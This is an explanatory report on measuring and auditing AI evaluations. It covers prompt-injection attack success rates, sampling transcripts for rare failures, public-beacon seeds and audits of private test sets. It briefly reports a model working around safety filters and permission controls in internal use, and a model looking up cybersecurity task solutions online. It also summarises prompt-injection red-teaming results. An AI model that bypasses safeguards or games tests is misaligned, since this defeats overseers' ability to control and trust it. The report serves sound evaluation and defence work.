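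The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safety filters send some requests to that model. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but it might have done worse on the others, because the filters determined which requests it answered.

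### What developers disclose

In mid-2026, the news site VentureBeat compared how AI developers report prompt-injection results. It found that Anthropic published results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no results for Gemini 3.

A developer could truthfully publish very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on which test environment and number of attempts it chose to report. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in one coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

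Stating the number of attempts doesn't make results from different cards comparable. Anthropic's May 2026 card gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an outside benchmark, while the September card gives them for 1, 10 and 15 on another. The September card also drops older models that participants in recent red-teaming competitions had targeted, because attacks designed for those models would make them look worse than models that hadn't been targeted. Dropping them allowed Anthropic to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. These changes are reasonable, but a lower number in a newer card doesn't necessarily show progress.

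The September card often gives enough detail to work out the number of successful attacks. In a computer-use test, Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% came from two successes in 2,800 attempts, and Opus 5's 0.18% from five. Anthropic says this difference is indistinguishable from noise. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when Anthropic added a defence. That is a rise from about 12 to 16 successes, each in 8,000 attempts, so chance is a better explanation than the defence making the model easier to attack.

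A public leaderboard from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute lists these counts. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had 1,613 successful attacks in 110,089 chats, or 1.47%. With the counts, readers can see that the gap between GPT-4o at 2.41% and o3 at 2.50% is too small to rank the two models, since o3's figure comes from only 13,958 chats.

In another public competition, reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios produced 8,648 successes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Such rates also depend on the participants' skill.

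### Which prompts and transcripts get examined

A test's prompts are a sample of the harmful requests people might make, and a different sample can give a very different result. In Larsen's study, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to a request had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Someone could make a model's refusals look much more or less consistent by changing the mix of topics.

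Some prompts don't belong in the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one of the prompts would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

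The sample of attacks matters just as much. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of prompt injection against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new one, which red-teamers developed for this model, succeeded 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured them on different ones, so they didn't inflate the 81% by choosing an attack that happened to suit the test tasks.

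An average rate also doesn't show which failures are serious. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25, but CAISI found large differences between tasks and recommends reporting each task's rate separately.

Transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test or in use, raise the same problem. One alarming transcript proves that a behaviour is possible, but nobody can tell how common it is without knowing how many transcripts the tester examined and how they chose them. Conversely, a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one:

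| True failure rate | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 30,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 95% |

When Anthropic monitored use of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with looser safeguards) inside the company, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A person reading 500 of those responses at random would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a case.

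Automated screening can search far more transcripts than people can read, but it finds only the failures it can recognise. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If n randomly chosen transcripts contain no failures, the true failure rate among unflagged transcripts is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 300 clean transcripts, the rate could still be up to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million unflagged transcripts.

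Running a model more times also gives reviewers more chances to catch it looking up solutions. In a separate review of 40 cybersecurity tasks, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, one where o3 had, and none for the other models, but it had run the tasks a different number of times for each model. If GPT-5's three cases had been among just 40 transcripts, a reviewer who read ten at random would have missed all three 41% of the time.

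The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the sample. When an AI assistant withstood 6,000 prompt-injection attempts, the rule put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%. Willison (2026) warned that the assistant's record gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

Testers can estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, even when the failures are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful response instead of waiting for one to occur. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Hand-picking the queries would spoil the forecast, because the highest probabilities would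 reflect the tester's choices instead of what users ask.

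## Can a public beacon choose the seed of an AI evaluation?

A public beacon can choose the seed of an AI evaluation if the evaluator first publishes a plan that fixes everything else about the test. The seed then comes from a beacon value generated after the plan is published. At least two studies in 2026 made their random choices this way. The method stops evaluators from picking a lucky seed, but it doesn't make a single run less noisy. It also depends on a trustworthy record of when the plan was published.

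### Skipping a block and rerunning a test

The table compares an Ethereum proposer who manipulates RANDAO by skipping blocks with an evaluator who reruns a test and reports the best score.

| | RANDAO proposer | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the outcome early | A proposer who holds all the remaining slots in the epoch | The evaluator, after every run |
| Outcomes to choose from | 2ᵏ with a tail of k slots, so usually one or two | As many as the evaluator can afford to run |
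| Price of each retry | A skipped block and its reward | Computing time |
| Who can notice | Everyone sees the empty slot, but nobody can prove the motive | Nobody outside the evaluator's organisation |
| What the chosen outcome is worth | Real blocks | A score that fresh runs are unlikely to match |

A party with 20% of the stake has no choice of outcome in 80% of epochs, and even the best withholding strategy earns it only 3.4% more blocks. An evaluator has no such limits and can report the best of ten runs. In the earlier example of a 30-question benchmark, this raises the expected score from 50% to 58%, and the only cost is a computing bill ten times as large.

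Ethereum's defences are hard to copy for AI evaluations. Fines and statistical tests for missed slots work because everyone knows from the protocol's public schedule how many blocks there should be. An evaluation has no schedule of runs unless the evaluator publishes one in advance.

Evaluators can reduce the gain from choosing a favorable seed by averaging scores over several runs, because a benchmark score is an estimate that becomes more precise with more runs. Averaging doesn't help a beacon, since its output doesn't estimate anything and combining ten outputs only produces another random number. In the 30-question example, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 5.3 for a single run. An evaluator who reported the highest of ten such averages, using a hundred runs in all, would gain 2.6 points, compared with 8 for reporting the highest of ten single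 runs.

A beacon entirely removes the gain from choosing seeds, but a single run with a beacon's seed would still typically miss the true score by about five points. It makes sense to reduce that error by deriving ten seeds from one beacon value and averaging the ten scores.

### Publish first, draw later

In the early 2000s, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, picked ten voting members of a committee each year from around 100 volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, described how to do this so that nobody could reasonably accuse the organiser of favouritism:

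1. Publish a numbered list of the volunteers, early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it.
2. Publish the exact algorithm and the future sources of randomness, such as particular draws of a government lottery.
3. When the numbers come out, hash them to select the members, and publish the working so that anyone can repeat it.

Much of the practical advice applies to AI tests too. The list must stay fixed after publication, because removing one name renumbers the others and can change every selection. Eastlake remarks that altering it even before the draw "just smells bad". Volunteers who may not be eligible should stay on the list, and the organiser can skip them if they are drawn. An evaluator who discovers a faulty question after publishing the plan could likewise keep it on the list and skip it, since deleting it might shift the random draws for every later question.

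Eastlake also anticipated a version of the last-revealer attack. If most of the randomness comes from the earlier sources, someone with a little influence over the last one can work out what result each possible value would give and steer the outcome. The last source should therefore supply plenty of randomness and be very hard to influence. Eastlake advises against stock prices because trading halts, mergers and changes in rounding had left organisers unsure which number to use, at a point when announcing a new source would have looked suspicious.

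Karamuk and colleagues trace the idea through later work. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed overseeing automated decisions with a combination of commitments and fair random choices. They warned that decision-makers could draw random values repeatedly and keep the one they preferred, and proposed taking the seed from a beacon.

According to Karamuk and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST describes a version for audits that fits on one line:

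seed = Hash(S ‖ R).

Here S is a statement that the auditor publishes in advance, R is a later beacon value, and ‖ joins the two end to end. NIST's beacon standard also removes most of the ambiguity that troubled the IETF, because each value has a number, a time stamp and a digital signature, and old values stay publicly available.

S has to be very detailed. Brandão (2021) points out in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that public auditability requires a precisely specified deterministic process as well as randomness. For an AI evaluation, this means fixing the model version, questions, prompts, temperature, number of runs and scoring program, along with a rule for runs that crash. The plan also has to identify a single beacon value. If it specified only "a drand round from 6 November", the evaluator could choose among 2,880 rounds.

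### Why the plan goes into the hash

If the evaluator publishes S before R exists, using R alone as the seed would be enough to prevent the evaluator from choosing a lucky one. Hashing S with R also ties the seed to one exact plan. If an evaluator quietly changed the temperature after the draw, a seed of R would still be correct, and a reader would have to compare the two plans to spot the change. Hash(S ‖ R) gives the altered plan a different seed, so anyone who recomputes the seed also checks the plan. The hash also gives different seeds to different studies that use the same beacon value.

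S still needs a reliable date, because without one, including it makes cheating easier. An evaluator who could write S after seeing R could get a completely new seed by adding a space to the text. By trying 1,000 versions of the plan, the evaluator in the 30-question example would have a 62% chance of finding a seed that gives the highest possible score of 67%. The evaluator could cheat just as well by registering many versions in advance and later hiding all but one.

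*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM...* (Panossian, 2026) shows one way to establish the date of a plan. The study tested whether language models write more similar programs from a theory when it is given as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. Panossian compiled the plan on 4 August 2026 and sealed it with a signed time stamp and three entries in OpenTimestamps, a service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain to date files. One exact future value of the NIST beacon then supplied 16 random bits. Each bit decided which slot in a pair of test slots got the instructions, and the other got the prose.

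This beacon value determined the assignment, but the models' answers still varied at random. The plan covered 320 requests to two OpenAI models and allowed only one attempt at each request. The one-attempt limit matters for models that run on a company's servers, because an evaluator may be unable to fix their seed.

The public draw also simplified the statistics. Sixteen fair bits allow 65,536 equally likely assignments, so Panossian could compare the actual result with the result each other assignment would have given if the format made no difference. The study passed 19 of its 108 checks against the registered criteria, and Panossian reported that the theory was unsupported.

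### Seeds from an earlier registration

In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) derived their seeds from a hash without a beacon. They trained a model to classify conflicts between Chinese laws and the lower-ranking rules that must comply with them, and compared it with a simpler model across 18 training seeds. They registered the plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website that keeps dated, unalterable copies of research plans.

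To choose the seeds, they hashed the file from an earlier registration and took the first eight digits of the hash, 8607bca5. They converted these from base 16 to decimal, giving 2,248,653,989, and used that number to start a random number generator. The generator picked 18 seeds and 12 spares from a pool that excluded seeds they had already used. The new registration contains the whole procedure, so anyone can repeat it.

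Liu and Tan write that this "rules out post-hoc seed selection as a source of inflation". It does rule out some kinds of selection. After registering the new study on 15 May, they could not replace an unlucky seed or keep adding seeds until the result improved.

However, the earlier registration dates from 14 May, so they could have calculated the seeds before registering the new study, tried them in private, and registered only if the results looked good. They could also have tried several recipes, such as using the last eight digits or a different pool, and kept the one with the best results. The hash can't show whether they did any of this, but there is no sign that they did. They also had little time, since the main comparison took 11.8 hours on one graphics card and the two registrations are only a day apart.

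Liu and Tan report an average gain of 0.92 points, with a standard deviation of 0.94 across the 18 seeds, so the standard error of the average is 0.22. Picking the better of two lists of seeds would add 0.12 points on average, which is about how far the result exceeded the 0.8 points that the plan required. A search over lists could therefore have turned a narrow failure into a pass. It could hardly have produced the whole gain, which is more than four standard errors above zero, because it would have to try tens of thousands of lists to get a gain that large by luck.

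Hashing the new registration instead would not have solved the problem, because the researchers could have reworded the file until its hash gave seeds they liked. They needed a value nobody could know until after they had registered.

The earlier registration, which covered nine seeds and an older version of the method, had also narrowly missed the standard. The next day's plan doubled the number of seeds and changed the method. Liu and Tan disclose this and later ran the older version on the new 18 seeds, where it gained 1.14 points. That supports their explanation that nine seeds were too few. No rule for deriving seeds can prevent a second attempt, but the dated registrations make it visible.

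Under their plan, a program handled every failure without using the scores, a safeguard worth copying. Otherwise, an evaluator could discard an unwelcome run by claiming that it crashed, much as the last revealer can withhold a value to avoid an unwelcome result. If the computer failed, the program retried the same seed up to twice, and if the training itself failed, it moved to the next spare seed. None of the 18 seeds needed replacing.

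### Seeds from the next drand round

In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, Bowen Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their seeds from a value that appeared only after they had registered their experiments. They wanted a statistical test of whether a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, takes the action into account. One of the registered experiments used a published world model for three Atari games.

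Their plan specified the first drand round scheduled at least two minutes after the start of the minute in which OSF recorded the registration. OSF recorded it at 06:27:24 on 6 November, so the round was the one scheduled for 06:29:00, 96 seconds later. The rule leaves no choice of round, and the draw always comes at least a minute after the registration.

They then hashed the plan's hash together with the value from drand, which is effectively NIST's formula. They hashed the result with a different fixed label for each seed they needed.

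The experiment did not run smoothly:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:27:24 | OSF records the registration |
| 06:29:00 | Scheduled time of the drand round |
| 06:32:52 | First run starts, and stops two minutes later |
| 07:58:58 | The researchers post an explanation of the first stop |
| 08:04:43 | Second run starts, and stops after a little over two hours |
| 11:33:24 | They post an explanation of the second stop |
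| 11:43:55 | Final run starts |
| 18:58:42 | They save the results to the study's repository |

A bug in the access log caused the first stop, after the program had generated a single game segment. The second came after 84 segments, when a rounding difference of 0.00000027 exceeded the registered limit of about 0.00000024. The largest difference in a pilot run had been 0.00000021, and Xu and colleagues admit that they should have noticed how close this was to the limit. They raised the limit to 0.00001.

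Restarts deserve suspicion because a rule that allows them can give a last revealer another draw. Here the researchers got no new draw, since they kept the same drand round and seeds. The final run also reproduced all 84 earlier segments exactly. By the second stop, the program had analysed some results, but only for control segments from one game, where there was no effect to find.

Nobody on the team verified drand's signature against its public key. Their program only saved the signature and checked its format. The same was true of a second registered experiment three days later, although the team did confirm that two independent servers gave the same value. Anyone can still verify the signature, so a false value would be easy to expose, but until somebody does, readers have to trust the researchers' copy of the value. The beacon also can't show whether the researchers ran anything privately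 once they knew the seeds.

Luck with seeds is very unlikely to have decided this result, because the researchers' proposed method detected the effect of the actions in all 96 test segments, while the usual way of pooling the evidence detected it in none. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the procedure is practical, since the first run began less than six minutes after registration and the researchers did all the computing on one laptop's graphics processor.

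### When a slow function would help

Using drand means trusting that no 11 of its members will conspire to compute future values. An evaluator who knew those values could try many versions of a plan in private and register the one that would score best.

Adding a verifiable delay function (VDF) would do little to prevent this. The conspirators would know the drand values months in advance, so they could wait out a delay of an hour or a day. They could also test many versions at once on separate machines.

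A VDF helps when someone can influence the random value just before it becomes final. Suppose four rival AI companies create a seed together because they don't trust any outside beacon. If the seed were the sum of their numbers, the last company to publish could choose it. The Unicorn protocol would prevent this by running the numbers through a VDF. A VDF could protect a seed based on a RANDAO value or a stock price in the same way.

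*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) examines the extreme case in which every participant is corrupt. If a beacon combines the participants' own contributions, they can then choose any output immediately and at no cost. In the paper's design, a delay limits them to candidates they evaluated before the submission window opened. With enough hardware for q evaluations, they get the best of q + 1 outcomes.

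This protects a lottery well but a benchmark poorly. If the conspirators can evaluate 1,000 candidates, their chance of getting a one-in-a-million outcome is only about 0.1%. But seeds that inflate a model's score are not rare. On the 30-question benchmark, 1,001 seeds would give a 62% chance of the highest possible score.

Evaluations can wait longer for a seed than blockchains can. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* describes the usual dilemma, in which a short delay weakens security and a long one slows the protocol down. A blockchain may be able to spare only a few seconds, but an evaluation that takes all day can wait another hour, which leaves a wide margin against an attacker with faster chips.

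For most evaluations, a simpler precaution is to hash together values from several independent sources, such as drand, the NIST beacon and a national lottery. A conspiracy would then have to predict all of them. Eastlake thought three or four sources were about right, because each extra one might be late or ambiguous. He also advised against any source that people might reasonably think the organiser could influence. By that standard, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should not rely on the NIST beacon alone, because CAISI is part of NIST.

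### Sealed scores for AI judges

Many evaluations use a language model to mark the answers, and a judge that knows which model wrote an answer may mark it differently. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose a form of commit-reveal to keep the marking blind:

1. The judge reads an anonymous answer, decides on a score, and publishes a hash of the score and a secret salt on a blockchain.
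2. The model that wrote the answer reveals its identity.
3. The judge publishes the score and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash.

After the first step, neither the judge nor the company that runs it can change the score. But the hash doesn't prove that the judge chose the score without knowing who the author was. The code that hides the author's name is part of the judge's software, so whoever runs the judge could remove that code. Pardasani and Singh also acknowledge that a judge might recognise a model by its writing style.

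An operator who learned the author's name could run the judge several times and commit to the most convenient score. Such grinding is pointless in commit-reveal randomness, because the result also depends on numbers that other parties are still hiding. A judge's score doesn't depend on anyone else's secret, so it is protected only as long as the operator doesn't know who the author is.

The evidence that knowing the author's name changes scores is weak. In a pilot study, seven models marked answers that three models had given to 58 questions, first without names and then with them. Of the 18 pairings of judge and author, two showed a difference significant at the 5% level on the 29 subjective questions, and one did on the 29 factual questions. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, at least three such results would occur about 27% of the time. None of the three remains significant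 after a standard correction for 36 tests.

Pardasani and Singh put more weight on narrower groups of questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT-OSS 120B's answers to political questions 1.56 points higher when it knew the name (p = 0.003), but this rests on nine questions. On questions about the international rivalry over computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers 7 points higher when it knew the name (p = 0.025). Dividing the questions into more groups gives more chances of finding a large difference by luck, so these figures are partly a result of picking the largest from many comparisons. The paper's definitions are also muddled, because its formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, which would make both of these gains losses.

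Pardasani and Singh call the work a pilot and say it needs repeating on a larger scale. They demonstrated the protocol on Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain for software testing. The demonstration showed that the code can check a hash, but it did not show how the system would cope with dishonest judges.

A judge can also decline to reveal its score after committing to it. The proposal includes no deadline, deposit or replacement for a judge that does this. Suppose three judges have committed to scores of 60, 70 and 80, which average 70. If the first judge learns that the answer came from a model it favours and withholds its score, the average rises to 75.

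Counting a missing score as zero would be worse, because a judge could then lower a rival model's result by withholding a score. Some of the beacon designs suggest a better solution, which is to let the other judges recover the missing score without that judge's help. Each judge could use a timed commitment, which anyone can force open with enough computation, or give the other judges encrypted shares of its score when it commits.

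## How can outsiders check a private test set by a random sample?

The owner of a private test can let outsiders judge its quality without publishing all of it. The owner commits to every question, and outsiders inspect a sample selected using a public random value. Election officials have checked machine counts in much the same way for years. The NoCherry protocol, published in November 2026, adapts the method to data that must stay secret. The check covers only the questions the owner committed to, so outsiders need other evidence that these were the right ones.

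### Why owners hide their questions

Developers train language models on text from the internet, so published test questions often end up in the training data. A model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Testing can leak questions too, because the maker of a closed model can keep whatever people send to the model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks this way. Developers can search their training data for copies, but Karamuk and colleagues point out that simple text matching misses rephrased questions.

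Keeping a test set private reduces leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions make sense and the official answers are right. The owner could publish a sample, but a sample the owner picks proves very little. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer. A random sample of 100 would contain about 20 of them, but an owner who knows which ones they are could publish 100 questions with correct answers.

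A rule requiring random selection doesn't help if insiders can get around it. Ohio law required counties to recount a random 3% of ballots by hand, and to recount all ballots if discrepancies persisted. Salon (2007) reported that prosecutors charged three election officials in Cuyahoga County over the 2004 recount. According to the charges, the officials secretly counted ballots beforehand to find precincts without discrepancies, then used those precincts as the random sample. A jury convicted two of them. They asked for a new trial, and the Election Law @ Moritz case file lists a news report of probation that November.

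### Dice and paper ballots

A risk-limiting audit compares randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes it as a recount that stops once the sample gives strong evidence for the reported outcome. Until then, officials keep counting, even if they have to count every ballot. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

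The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets a maximum risk limit of 5% for statewide contests in counties whose machines keep a record of each ballot. Those counties follow this procedure:

1. On the tenth day after the election, each county sends the state a list of its ballot batches, the machine's record of every ballot, and a hash of each file.
2. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting. At least 20 rolls make up the seed.
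3. A published program expands the seed into a selection of ballots.
4. Audit boards with members from different parties retrieve those ballots and compare them with the machine's records.

The counties must send their files before the roll. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, explain that someone who could still change the results afterwards would know exactly which ballots the auditors would never examine. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, gives the same rule.

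In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind by rolling 20 ten-sided dice (Radcliffe 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Sixteen states already used the method. The same month, randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 dice to start a record 20 audits (WSB-TV 2026, *Georgia election 2026*).

The strength of the evidence from a random sample of ballots depends on the number in the sample and hardly at all on the number in the state. One critic's objection that the Texas audit looks at only a fraction of the votes therefore matters less than it seems. The reported margin in the Texas Senate race was 12 points, roughly 56% to 44%. If the candidates had tied, 500 random ballots would give the reported winner 56% or more only about 0.4% of the time.

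Calandrino and colleagues doubted that onlookers could spot a skilled cheat using sticky or weighted dice. They suggested that officials, candidates and citizens each roll dice at home, bring the numbers in sealed envelopes and drop them into a transparent locked box. Officials then open the envelopes, and a program combines the numbers into a seed. This is a paper version of commit-reveal, and one honest participant is enough to make it fair. It also avoids the last-revealer attack, because nobody can take an envelope back after seeing the other numbers.

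The Colorado Secretary of State reports that audits since 2017 have never found a discrepancy caused by a faulty voting system. That record shows that the audits are practical, but it can't show how well they would catch a wrong outcome.

### NoCherry step by step

NoCherry replaces the dice with drand and the state office with several independent servers. Suppose an owner has 1,000 questions and has agreed to reveal 10% of them.

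1. The owner hashes each question, adds a secret random salt and hashes the result again. The owner then signs the list of 1,000 salted hashes, together with the share to reveal and the number of the current drand round.
2. The owner sends the signed list to all the servers at once. Each server records the time and accepts the list only if the drand value that will pick the sample is still more than a second away.
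3. Two rounds after the one named in the list, drand publishes that value. Each server hashes it with the list, as in NIST's formula, to pick 100 questions.
4. Each server signs a receipt that contains the list, the time of registration, the drand value and the selection.
5. The owner reveals the 100 questions and their salts.
6. Anyone with the receipts and the revealed questions can check the signatures and hashes and repeat the selection. This requires no contact with the servers, so it still works if they have shut down.

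The salts keep the unrevealed questions private, even from the servers.

The list specifies a drand round because messages reach servers at different times. NoCherry uses drand's faster network, which publishes a value every three seconds. If each server used the next value published after the list arrived, two servers could pick different samples. Karamuk and colleagues tried this with three servers and artificial delays. The servers used different rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and their samples differed in 208 of those. When the list fixed the round, servers that accepted the same list always picked the same sample.

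The drawback is that a server has to refuse a list that arrives late. An owner has between two and five seconds to reach every server. When the owner's software used its own clock to help choose the round, the servers accepted 97% of submissions, and failures occurred only with the longest delays.

### What the auditor has to trust

The guarantee holds only if any drand members who conspire are too few to compute values in advance, and at least one of the servers the auditor requires reports the registration time honestly. NoCherry also relies on standard assumptions about its hash function and digital signatures. Karamuk and colleagues sketch arguments for their security claims but do not give full proofs.

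A dishonest server could help the owner by waiting for the drand value, accepting a list made to suit that value, and signing it with a false earlier time. Nobody could detect this from that server's receipt. The auditor therefore decides in advance which servers must sign, so the owner would have to corrupt all of them.

Karamuk and colleagues suggest adding an outside time stamp in future. One service they cite, OpenTimestamps, relies on Bitcoin blocks, which arrive only about every ten minutes, so its stamps couldn't separate events a few seconds apart. The selection would have to wait much longer than that, which wouldn't be a problem for most audits.

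### How likely is the sample to catch a bad question?

If k of n questions are bad and the sample contains m questions, the chance that it includes at least one bad question is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m questions from n. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good questions. These are some of the results from Karamuk and colleagues:

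| Questions in the test | Questions revealed | 1 bad question | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 23% | 42% | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 41% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 41% | 65% | Over 99% |

A 10% sample will almost certainly include at least one of fifty bad questions, but it will usually miss a single bad one. This is often good enough for a benchmark, since ten bad questions in 1,000 can change a score by at most one percentage point. It would be much less reassuring in a security audit, another use that Karamuk and colleagues propose, because a single hidden flaw could be serious.

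The figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad question they see. If they recognise 80% of them, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad questions falls from 65% to about 57%.

A small sample can still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Suppose an owner hides one bad question, gaining G if the audit misses it and losing R if the audit catches it. If the audit samples 10% of the questions, R must be more than nine times G to make honesty the better choice. At 5%, R must be more than 19 times G.

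Audits also use up the test, because questions that outsiders have seen may leak. If each audit reveals a fresh random 10% of the same set, outsiders will have seen more than half of it after seven audits.

### Registering until the sample looks good

An owner can defeat the sample by registering the same questions many times. Changing the order, the salts or one dummy question produces a new list, and each list gets its own random selection. The owner then publishes only the receipt for the most favorable sample. This is called grinding. Naming the drand round doesn't prevent it, because the owner can name the same round for every list.

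If one sample catches the owner with probability P, the chance that at least one of g independent attempts lets the owner escape is 1 − Pᵍ. With ten bad questions in 1,000 and a 10% sample, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. With fifty bad questions, they raise it from 0.45% to 2.2%.

An owner could try more than five lists. A laptop took less than 0.3 seconds to prepare and sign a list of 100,000 questions, so it could prepare a thousand lists in under five minutes. If the servers accepted them all, an owner with fifty bad questions would have about a 99% chance of avoiding detection.

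NoCherry allows only one registration per name. A name consists of the owner's public key, a label for a series of audits and a number within that series. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers beforehand, and every server must sign a receipt for the same list. An honest server refuses to sign for a second list under the same name. As long as one server is honest, at most one list can collect all the receipts, even if the other servers help the owner cheat.

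The owner could still abandon a bad draw. The drand value is public, so the owner knows the sample before the auditor has seen any receipt, and could then hide the registration, blame a broken server and ask for a new name. That excuse would be believable, because at least one of the three servers refused the list in 14 of 140 trials with the better clock method.

The auditor therefore asks every required server what it has registered under the name. If any server has a list the owner signed, the audit must use that list, and the audit fails if the owner can't produce all the receipts and selected questions. The auditor agrees to a new name only if every server answers and none has a list under the old name.

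This rule is harsh on an honest owner whose message arrives late at one server. The same problem arises in public beacons that penalize silence, but a beacon must still produce a number for everyone who depends on it, while an audit can be allowed to fail. Using a later drand value would give messages more time to arrive and make accidental failures rarer.

The rule protects only auditors who insist on an agreed name. Anyone can create a new key for free, so an auditor who accepts any key gives the owner as many attempts as before. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark run by several institutions, each with a single invited participant, which would limit these attempts. They haven't yet published measurements from that deployment. Their tests used three servers on a local testbed, so they haven't measured delays between distant servers either.

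### PeerBench and TRUCE

NoCherry grew out of *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), with which it shares two authors. The earlier paper proposed PeerBench, a platform on which contributors write secret tests and commit to both the questions and the scoring program. Public randomness determines which small parts of each test reviewers inspect. This random sample is needed only until the platform retires the test and publishes all of it, along with the models' answers. Anyone can then check every question against the commitment.

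PeerBench also requires deposits from contributors and reviewers, who can lose them for misconduct. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see others' earlier ratings. A reviewer could therefore gain reputation by copying them, while one who spots a flaw that the others missed could lose it. Sealing all the ratings until the last one arrives would prevent copying, but a reviewer who correctly disagreed with the rest could still lose reputation.

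In TRUCE, a system by Rajore and colleagues, the owner commits to every question and an auditor chooses which ones to open. If fewer than 95% of the questions are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most 0.6%. This convinces the auditor, who made the random choice, but anyone else has to trust that the auditor didn't choose questions to please the owner. A public beacon removes the need for that trust.

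Rajore and colleagues also raise a problem that random selection can't solve. An owner could show the auditor a good test and then score models on a bad one. They propose a cryptographic proof that the scored test matches the commitment, or special hardware that checks the match while keeping the test and the model private. In their experiments, running Llama 2 7B on such hardware took about 1% longer than usual. A fully cryptographic evaluation took about 230 times as long.

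NoCherry has the same gap, since it proves nothing about which questions the owner used for scoring. In the planned video benchmark, institutions will commit to the models' responses as well as the test cases. Auditors could then check the sampled test cases together with the models' responses to them.

### Checking the score instead of the questions

A random sample can also help outsiders check a developer's reported score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which the developer runs most of the test and the auditor repeats a small part.

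Suppose a developer claims that a model gets 90% of answers right. An auditor working alone would need about 3,600 answers to measure this to within one percentage point. Instead, the developer can supply the mark for each of 3,600 randomly chosen questions. The auditor confirms that the marks average 90%, then runs the model on a random 300 of those questions. To raise the average by one point, the developer must falsify at least 1% of the marks, and the auditor would then catch at least one false mark about 95% of the time.

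To detect an error half as large, the developer needs four times as many answers but the auditor needs only twice as many checks. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can improve on those rates.

A lottery or beacon can choose the 3,600 questions after the developer has fixed the model, and any number of auditors can then reuse them. But each auditor must keep its choice of 300 secret until the developer has supplied all the marks, because a developer who knew which 300 would be checked could falsify only the other marks.

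Reusing questions this way works best when a public program generates them. If the questions must come from real users, the auditor has to collect all 3,600, even though it runs the model on only 300. Generated questions are cheaper, but the result then applies only to them. If the generator's output differs from real use by one percentage point in total, the overall score can be off by at most one point. With the same mismatch, the score for a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases can be off by up to 50 points.

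Human judgement limits precision further. If the developer's markers and the auditor's markers differ by three points on average, the method works only when the gap between an acceptable and an unacceptable error is more than six points. Karamuk and colleagues note that the work reports no implementation.

### What no sample can show

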